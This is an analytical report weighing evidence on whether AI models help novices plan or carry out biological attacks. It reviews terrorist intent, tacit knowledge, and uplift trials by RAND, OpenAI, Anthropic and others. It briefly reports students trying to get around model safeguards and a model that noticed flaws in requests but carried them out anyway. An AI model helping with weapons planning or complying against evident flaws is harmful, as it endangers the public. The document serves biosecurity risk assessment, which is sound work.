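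These studies are evidence against the idea that terrorists are too poorly educated to use a technical tool. An engineer might also follow a model's explanations more easily than someone with no technical training. But an engineer who has never worked in a biology laboratory is still a novice at laboratory work, and choosing to study engineering does not indicate whether a person is interested in disease. The attackers in Bergen and Pandey's study used bombs and hijacked aircraft, so their education evidently did not lead them away from conventional methods.

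### How much do we know about intent?

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to cause an epidemic, but several thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible. There is little data to support either judgment.

Ricin cases show how incomplete the public record may be. Only about eight ricin incidents in the United States have become public this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they strongly believed that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, over 30 times the public rate. American state and local authorities do not have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop, and may choose not to publicize a case.

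Outsiders can't check the specialists' estimate, so it is better evidence of uncertainty than of a particular number. Ricin isn't contagious, and a person who wants to poison someone with it may have no interest in starting an epidemic. Even if the estimate is correct, the number of people seeking a contagious weapon could be close to zero.

Interest can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five to more than 15 a year in the 2010s, and individuals with no connection to a group carried out about half of them. Low interest in biological weapons today is therefore a weak guide to interest ten years from now, particularly if one widely reported attack inspires others.

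Al-Qaeda's leaders have repeatedly declared an interest in weapons of mass destruction. Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Harmouch describes four al-Qaeda texts published in 2022 and 2023 that promote or discuss such weapons. The Islamic State's weekly newspaper included biological warfare in a May 2026 graphic about types of war, according to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence, Ebola, and the Rising Threat of Jihadi Bioterrorism* (2026).

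These statements show that neither organization rejects biological weapons on principle. They are weaker evidence that either is working on them, because a threat is easy to publish and can frighten people even if nothing follows. In one of the four texts, al-Qaeda's de facto leader, Saif al-Adel, mostly presents weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent. He argues that possessing them is essential, but that using them would depend on what the enemy did. A group that wants a deterrent has less reason to start an epidemic than a cult that wants the world to end.

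COVID-19 provided a rough test of whether seeing a pandemic would make terrorists want to cause one. RAND examined what al-Qaeda and the Islamic State said about the pandemic and found no causal link between it and any increased interest in biological weapons, although al-Qaeda's propaganda described the economies of major nations as lying in ruin. Ackerman and colleagues, relying mainly on expert judgment rather than a count of new plots, expected interest to rise slightly among apocalyptic cults and some environmental and far-right extremists, and to stay the same or fall among most other groups.

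RAND's finding supports the view that seeing how much harm a disease can do isn't enough to make large jihadist groups pursue biological weapons. It is weaker evidence about lone actors, who may never publish their views and have fewer supporters to protect. The pandemic made biology look more destructive without making biological weapons much easier to build. A capable AI model might make them easier to build without making biology look more destructive, and nobody has yet observed how terrorists' interest responds to that change.

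## What makes a biological weapon hard to build, and which difficulties could a model reduce?

A person trying to build a biological weapon must know what to do, have the skill to do it, get the materials without being caught, and release the agent so that it reaches people. An AI model that answers questions or comments on photographs could help somewhat with all of these. It helps most with knowledge, which many specialists consider the smallest obstacle. They disagree most about whether a model can also replace laboratory skill.

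### What advice can and cannot supply

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, that finding instructions isn't the hard part. Scientific papers have described most of the relevant methods for decades, and language models have made those methods faster to find and easier to follow. However, a beginner may not notice when a model is wrong, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out that misleading answers can lead users to pursue approaches that don't work.

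Hands-on skill is harder to pass on in words. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times themselves. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with a George Mason University specialist on weapons programs, gives the example of biologists who sometimes say their cells look happy but can't explain to a beginner what a happy cell looks like. A model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, but the user still has to practice.

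A model's advice can't supply a laboratory, a sample or money. It could help someone plan and organize the work, as with any other project, but suppliers and police can still stop them. However, *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that handling living organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining them, because they change and react unpredictably to their surroundings.

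Secrecy makes the other problems worse. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that hiding a program restricts how knowledge spreads among the people working on it. They can't freely consult outsiders, and the threat of a police raid or an inspection may make them stop work or move their equipment. A model might help a little, because a person can question it without recruiting a colleague, but its developer may be monitoring the conversation.

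Release is a separate problem, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at it too. The cult made mistakes in both producing and spreading what it believed was anthrax, and harmed no one when it sprayed the material from a Tokyo rooftop. Experts disagree about how big an obstacle release would be with a contagious agent, which spreads by itself once enough people are infected. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well because most tests of AI models deal with designing and producing a pathogen. A model could help plan a release, but an attacker can't learn from it whether an untested weapon will work.

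### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The main evidence that skill matters more than information comes from government weapons programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union recruited leading virologists for a new institute called Vector. Even with training from experienced weapons scientists, they needed about five years to learn the work. Veterans of the American program said it took about two decades to understand its agents well enough to use them as weapons.

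Written instructions were not enough to reproduce a Soviet anthrax weapon, even when they came with samples. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a factory in Kazakhstan that received extensive instructions for a weapon designed in Russia. The staff couldn't produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. Some of the necessary knowledge belonged to individuals who didn't know they had it, and some existed only in teams and was lost when the teams broke up. On this view, even perfect instructions from a model would not supply that knowledge.

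These programs are an imperfect guide to terrorism. A government that wants a reliable arsenal sets a higher standard than an attacker who wants one crude weapon, so five years is not an estimate of how long a terrorist would need. But the Soviet scientists had advantages that no terrorist has, including money, expert teachers and a state that protected them.

Critics say the cases are out of date. Righetti notes that many claims about tacit knowledge rest on examples from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler and training material much easier to find. People also vary a great deal in how fast they learn. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technology after another would put biological weapons within reach of the untrained, but that expertise has remained the obstacle.

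*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and concludes that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work. But the work was chemistry, and part of the argument that biological weapons are hard to build is that living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals. The paper also draws on conversations with three AI models from 2024. Such conversations can show that the advice is accurate, but not that a beginner could act on it.

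Recent models have also done well on a test that includes some questions meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the multiple-choice test, which was written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Every model tested scored above 63 percent, the 80th-percentile score among human experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

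Götting suggests that people may call such knowledge "tacit" because it takes years of experience to connect so many scattered facts and hold them in mind. A model can do this without that experience. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, likewise says that models can substitute for knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips that someone could write down.

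Both sides may be partly right. A written test can measure only the part of a skill that can be put into words, and models have evidently learned a lot of that part. Only laboratory work can show how much of the skill cannot be put into words, and whether a beginner can succeed without that part.

### How many people could succeed in a laboratory?

Righetti compares two sets of expert estimates of how likely people are to succeed at making a known virus in a laboratory without AI help. The estimates don't cover the chance of carrying out an attack.

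| Source of estimate | Skilled biologists | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 12 experts, 2024 | 55–75% | 0–5% |
| Derived from a 2025 forecasting survey | about 11% | about 1% |
| Righetti's own judgment | about 20% | about 1% |

The groups don't match exactly. The panel considered "highly skilled individuals" and "novices", while the other two rows refer to people with doctorates in laboratory biology and people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

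A bigger difference is that the survey figures allow for people giving up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong records as general forecasters. Righetti combined the experts' median answers on how long someone would keep trying and how likely they were to succeed after that much effort. The experts thought only about 35 percent would still be trying after three months, and about 5 percent after a year. They gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months but 7 percent after twelve.

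The two sources therefore disagree less about novices than they appear to, and early quitting explains some of their disagreement about skilled biologists. Most beginners would quit within months, perhaps because easier kinds of attack exist, so a model that helped only the most persistent would add few successes. To make a large difference, it would have to speed up people who would otherwise stop after three to six months.

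Much of the disagreement is real, however. Survey answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Small differences matter because the groups are large. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people have a science or engineering degree and enough money for the equipment, so each percentage point represents 200,000 people, almost none of whom want to hurt anyone.

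Knowing the work well may not help an expert predict how beginners will do. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions for a 2025 laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 30 percent of novices using only the internet to complete the three main tasks, and the median general forecaster expected 8 percent. The actual figure was just under 7 percent. Only 17 virologists took part, but their error fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that skilled people are often unaware of what they know. Former weapons scientists she interviewed first said that a terrorist could easily make a biological weapon, then changed their minds when she asked them to describe the whole process.

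### Why one difficulty matters less than several

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attacker gets through only if the holes line up. No single obstacle stops every attacker, and if one is removed, the others will still stop some of them.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attacker has an independent 1 in 10 chance of overcoming each of the four difficulties: knowledge, skill, materials and secrecy, and release. The chance of overcoming all four is 1 in 10,000. A model that removed the knowledge problem completely would raise it to only 10 in 10,000. If the model removed the skill problem as well, the chance would be 100 in 10,000. Removing the second difficulty therefore adds 90 successes per 10,000 attempts, compared with nine for the first.

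The effect of removing a difficulty depends on how many attackers it would have stopped. If 9 in 10 attackers could already find the knowledge they needed, the starting chance of success would be 9 in 10,000, and removing that difficulty would raise it only to 10 in 10,000. The dispute over tacit knowledge therefore matters, because a model that supplies only information would change very little if information was never the main obstacle.

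A model could also have a large effect without eliminating any of the difficulties. If it raised the chance of overcoming each of the four from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, the chance of overcoming all four would rise 16-fold, but only to 16 in 10,000. A test of one step would show only a doubling. Peppin and colleagues therefore recommended studying the whole chain from idea to attack. In 2024 they knew of no experiment that had linked better access to information with success at the later stages.

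Multiplying the chances like this assumes that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. Righetti points out that this is probably wrong, because a person who manages the laboratory work is likely to be unusually capable or persistent, and so more likely to manage the rest. But people who would have failed at the laboratory work without a model's help may also be more likely to fail at the steps it can't help with.

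AI systems could reduce several difficulties at once if they began to do the work as well as explain it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the distinctive danger as a single automated system that combines knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical work. Today's automated laboratories are mostly built for particular tasks, and experts have to adjust them for each new one. But even the most skeptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. That would weaken the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier far more than improvements in a model's written answers would.

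A shooting involves few of these difficulties in places where people can legally buy a gun. The manufacturer has already done the technical work, the buyer doesn't have to hide the purchase, and using the weapon takes little training. According to Transformer, the average American mass shooter is a man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise or resources. The main remaining difficulty is keeping the plan secret. In countries with strict gun laws, getting the weapon may be the hardest part, and a chatbot can't supply one.

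A model could therefore multiply the success rate of biological attacks by much more than that of shootings. If 600 in 1,000 conventional attacks already succeed, as in the invented figures used earlier, even perfect advice could not double that number.

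## How much does a model help with questions and plans on a computer?

Knowledge is the easiest of the four difficulties to test, because people can answer questions or write a plan without handling anything dangerous. The first two controlled trials appeared in January 2024 and found no clear benefit from a model. Since 2025, several trials have found large gains on hard biology questions and written laboratory protocols. But the largest trial of attack plans, from July 2026, found no substantial gain in biology.

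### Two trials of early models

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two language models available in summer 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and most teams included someone with experience in biology.

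Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan received one score for biology and one for operations, and the researchers combined them by taking the square root of their product. This gives a plan with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its combined score was 2.37 rather than 2.88.

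Plans from teams with only the internet scored an average of 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have appeared about 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Scores for the teams with a model ranged from 1.98 to 5.11, a spread much larger than the average difference between teams with and without one. A 95 percent interval for that difference, calculated from the published scores, runs from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.8.

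Results from three extra teams, all with a model, also suggest that the people mattered more than the model. Two teams with little experience in either biology or language models scored only 2.12 and 1.25. A team of language-model specialists got the highest score in the trial, 5.24. However, only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of that team's score mainly to its careful reading of scientific papers.

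OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested people working alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were at student level, with at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts in that half used a version that did not refuse risky questions, while the students used the ordinary one.

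Participants had five hours for five research tasks, each related to a different stage of an attack. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with the model. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. It also made answers somewhat more complete, although this may only be because models write more detail than people do. The model saved no time, and people with it found the tasks about as difficult as people without it did.

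None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many measures at once. Without such a correction, about one in 20 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the model gave no help. OpenAI says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only measure.

A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out an effect. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants, and that a single number may not show why a plan was unlikely to work. OpenAI also questioned the usual standard of proof, because it is designed to prevent false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger could do much more harm. Together, the two trials are good evidence that the models of 2023 did not greatly improve people's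 ability to plan an attack, but only weak evidence against a small improvement.

### Novices and difficult biology questions

Later trials used much better models. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people. One group had basic internet resources, and the others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

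Gupta and colleagues list uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, so people with Opus 4, the stronger model, scored about two and a half times as high as the comparison group. Each group was so small that one or two unusually capable participants could have changed the ratio considerably. The ratios also don't show whether anyone wrote a plan that would work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026, provides the clearest evidence of a large gain. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The model group could use several leading 2025 models and compare the models' answers. The comparison group could search the internet but had to avoid AI-written search results.

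With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The gain is large, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. On several tests, participants had to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. With four statements, someone guessing at random would be right about one time in 16, and less often with a longer list.

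Novices with models outscored experts who used the internet but not AI on three of the four tests that had scores for such experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models, while the experts scored 22.2 percent. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3 percent and experts scored 31 percent. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5 percent to the novices' 25.3 percent with models.

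This does not mean that a novice with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and nobody tested how well they would have done with a model. The comparison also depends on only ten novices, who had no scientific background and answered the written tests sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 did programming and longer tasks. Each of the ten answered many questions, which makes their scores more precise, but they may not be typical of novices.

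Novices who could consult a model often did worse than a model working alone. In molecular biology, a model alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the novices' score. Some participants may have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with models did better, scoring 27.8 percent compared with 21.1 percent for the best model alone. However, a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting results for it early.

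Models did not help on one of the eight task sets, a long design problem in virology. People with models scored 53.4 percent and people without them scored 58.2 percent, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper needed for the task, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit of a model. If they are right, much of the gain on other tasks may come from help finding the relevant information. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

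### Trained biologists and written protocols

People with more training might get more out of a model, since they can ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic published a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview that included two trials of biologists with doctorates or similar training but no background in biological weapons. Anthropic measured how much the model helped compared with the tools of 2023, so the baseline does not rise with each new model.

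In the first trial, participants had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. Six used only the internet, ten had an older model (Claude Opus 4.6), and twelve had Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. They had up to 16 hours over three days. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

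People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than people with only the internet. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the group with Opus 4.6. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

An earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than with the newer Opus 4.6. The groups were small, and participants in the earlier trial had four days instead of three, so a difference of about one failure may be weak evidence of a difference between the models. Mythos Preview also made five attempts without a human partner and averaged 4.0 failures. The biologists therefore added little, if anything, to what the model could write alone.

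In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop detailed plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group with only internet access, so this trial cannot measure uplift as the first one can. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They found the results similar to those for earlier models.

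In a separate test, more than a dozen experts rated the model's usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that it could save an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights that only a few world experts could provide.

Anthropic reported a more striking result for the next model, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. In this defensive exercise, six teams designed protection for a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist produced better plans than all three teams with a plant disease expert. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

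Anthropic inferred that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Graders had to estimate the time saving by judgment because no team did the task without AI. The exercise suggests that a trained biologist with a model can do good work outside their own field, which could matter for attackers too, but the result does not apply to novices.

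Mythos 5 did not do as well with attack plans. Five teams of non-experts said it helped them moderately or a great deal with most of the work, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

### Attack plans by 527 non-experts

The largest study came out in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 140 of them worked on biology, and they all received the same scenario, in which a lone attacker with a small budget wants to cause mass casualties.

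One group planned for six hours with a frontier model that had not yet been released, and another planned with only a search engine. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then returned for four hours to revise it with the model. This design measures help in creating a plan separately from help in improving one. Technical experts and specialists in terrorism or security graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

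The researchers called a gain "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise. None of the biology measures met this standard. Radiological weapons were the only category with a material gain, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat test after the developers added protections.

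This is stronger evidence than the RAND trial, because the researchers compared about 140 biological plans written from scratch, while RAND's main comparison had only 12. But the standard for "material uplift" was demanding. A model had to help people both write new plans and revise old ones, so the finding of "no material uplift" leaves room for smaller or narrower benefits. The experts also judged that 19 percent of the biology plans written with the model contained instruction as good as a specialist teacher with a doctorate would give, but this was evidently not enough to make the plans much better overall.

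The graders also estimated how likely the plans were to work. For biology plans written with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while the security specialists put it at about 20 percent. Because the two panels disagreed so widely about the same plans, and nobody carried the plans out, neither figure is a reliable estimate of what would happen in a real attack.

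### Why did the results change?

The early trials found little or no benefit from using a model, but many of the later ones found a large benefit. Better models may explain the difference, but the researchers also changed the tasks, the time limits and the versions of the models they tested.

| Trial | Time allowed | Task | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 80 hours per person | Complete attack plan | No clear difference |
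| OpenAI, 2024 | 5 hours | Five research tasks | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to 2 days | Plan to acquire a weapon | Uplift ratios of 1.70 and 2.53 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Biology questions and programming | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 16 hours | Laboratory protocol | Significantly better protocols |
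| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 6 hours, or 4 hours to revise | Complete attack plan | No material gain in biology |

Models have improved at answering biology questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the leading model in the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 percent. Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent in April 2026, and Anthropic reported 56 percent for Mythos 5 two months later. Models now pass this test so easily that we can no longer learn much from it about how the danger is changing.

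Refusals probably hid some of what the early models could do. One of the models in the RAND trial refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. In OpenAI's study, the experts used a version that did not refuse, while the students used the ordinary model and spent part of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', but we can't attribute the whole difference to refusals, because the experts also knew more biology.

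Anthropic removed the safeguards in its main trials, so the results show what the model can do, and an ordinary customer might get less help. The models in the February 2026 trial of novices still had their safeguards, yet almost 90 percent of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with them. Many of their questions may never have triggered a safeguard, so this does not mean that they all got around one.

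More time seems to help people who have a model. In the February 2026 trial, their scores on most tests improved as they kept working, while the scores of people with only the internet hardly changed. But extra time cannot explain the overall pattern, because the RAND teams had far more time than anyone else and showed no measurable gain.

The type of task may matter as much as the model. Language models are well suited to questions with known answers and to protocols that scientists have already published. An attack plan requires many decisions that have to fit together, and one bad decision can spoil the rest. This could explain why Gupta and colleagues found little uplift in biology, although the other trial had found a lot five months earlier. Their participants also had less time and only one model, and the two studies marked answers in completely different ways. An odds ratio of 4.16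 on test questions and a ratio of 2.53 on a graded plan measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study.

### Does a better answer make someone more dangerous?

A more accurate written answer makes a person more dangerous only if they can find and correct its remaining errors and then act on it. In Anthropic's protocol trial, people with Mythos Preview made about four critical errors on average, and people with Opus 4.6 made about seven. A protocol with either number of critical errors would fail if followed exactly.

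Suppose, to use invented figures, that a skilled biologist has an even chance of correcting each error in a protocol and a beginner has a one-in-ten chance. With seven errors, the biologist would end up with a working protocol about 1 time in 128 and the beginner 1 time in 10 million. If a better model cut the errors to four, the biologist would succeed 1 time in 16 and the beginner 1 time in 10,000. The beginner's chances improve by a larger factor, 1,000 compared with eight, but the biologist gains about 550 successes per 10,000 attempts and the beginner only one. If errors work roughly this way, the same improvement in a model adds much more danger per person among people who already have some training.

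Novices are also poor judges of their own answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 percent of the time with models and 35 percent without. Several testers of Mythos Preview found the model most helpful on subjects they knew least about, but one expert tester warned that they might have been unable to see its mistakes there.

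The models' judgment was also weak. Graders of the April 2026 attack plans noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, so an attacker who started with a bad idea might get a longer and more convincing version of it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 often detected a flaw in a request and carried it out anyway. Both models also tended to choose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work.

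This is reassuring only while the weakness lasts. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rarest weapons expertise depended mostly on failures of this kind. The models already have the factual knowledge, so better judgment could make them considerably more useful to an attacker without much change in their scores on biology tests.

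The trials may also underestimate what people could do with present models. Novices often score lower than the model they are consulting, so they could improve by learning to use it better or by letting it do more of the work. Participants in the February 2026 written tests were mostly paid by the hour and had no reward for good results, whereas a committed attacker might spend months on a plan. On the other hand, the participants did not have to hide their work or find money and materials.

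A written plan doesn't show whether its author could do the laboratory work, where controlled trials have so far found smaller gains from using a model. Anthropic says that even if a protocol got a perfect score, a significant gap would remain between writing it and carrying it out. OpenAI found that detailed information about dangerous biology was already easier to find online than it had expected, yet biological attacks remained rare. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access or practical expertise was more likely to be holding people back than a lack of information.

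None of these trials included planning a shooting, a bombing or a vehicle attack, so they can show that a model helps with some biological tasks, but not that it helps more with biology than with conventional violence. In the closest comparison, Gupta and colleagues compared the model's help across four kinds of unconventional weapon and found that it helped least with biology.

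## How much does a model help a beginner in a real laboratory?

Researchers have published only one large controlled trial of AI help with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, beginners who could use the leading AI models were no more likely to finish a demanding set of tasks than beginners who had only the internet. The AI group got somewhat further through the individual steps. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

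### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

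Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The laboratory was fully equipped, but the staff told them only the goal of each task and how to work safely. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as many times as they liked.

Three "core" tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. Participants also had a warm-up task in handling small amounts of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

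People in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the other group. Four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The team registered its main measure in advance, so it could not choose a more favorable one afterward. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

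### Only nine people finished

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) did so. The counts for single tasks below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
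| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The trial provides no evidence that models helped people finish. The statistical test was designed to detect only a benefit from models, and if they made no difference, the model group would do at least this well about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759). But if two more people with models had succeeded, the model group would have had the higher success rate.

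The trial would probably have found "no significant difference" even if the models had helped quite a lot. The internet group had five successes, so the model group would have needed about 13, or 2.6 times as many, for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

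After pilot tests, the researchers assumed that about 19 percent of people would finish the tasks using the internet and 40 percent using models, a difference that 150 participants would have been enough to detect. But assembling DNA and producing the virus turned out to be far harder than they expected.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

More people succeeded with models than without in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 11 more people succeeded with models, and the group with models took about six fewer days on average. The difference in successes narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without.

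That second result is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and four independent tests have almost a one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Leaving out people who stopped attending can also make the groups less comparable, because people in each group may have left for different reasons.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access reducing the success rate by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. They estimated the chance that access helped at all to be about 86 percent.

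The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 7 in 100 beginners would finish with only the internet, about 9 in 100 would finish with models, though the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 16. A fivefold or tenfold increase is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

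People with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. The exception was the final step in assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the figure as 16 of 17 steps.

Either count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the eighth step of a task has also completed the seven before it, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every step. Partial progress still matters, because someone who gets further might finish if given more time.

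Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the tasks themselves probably don't explain these changes.

### What did forecasters expect?

Most people who predicted the result expected a much larger benefit. Parry and colleagues surveyed the 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts, and 30 "superforecasters" (general forecasters with strong records).

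| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
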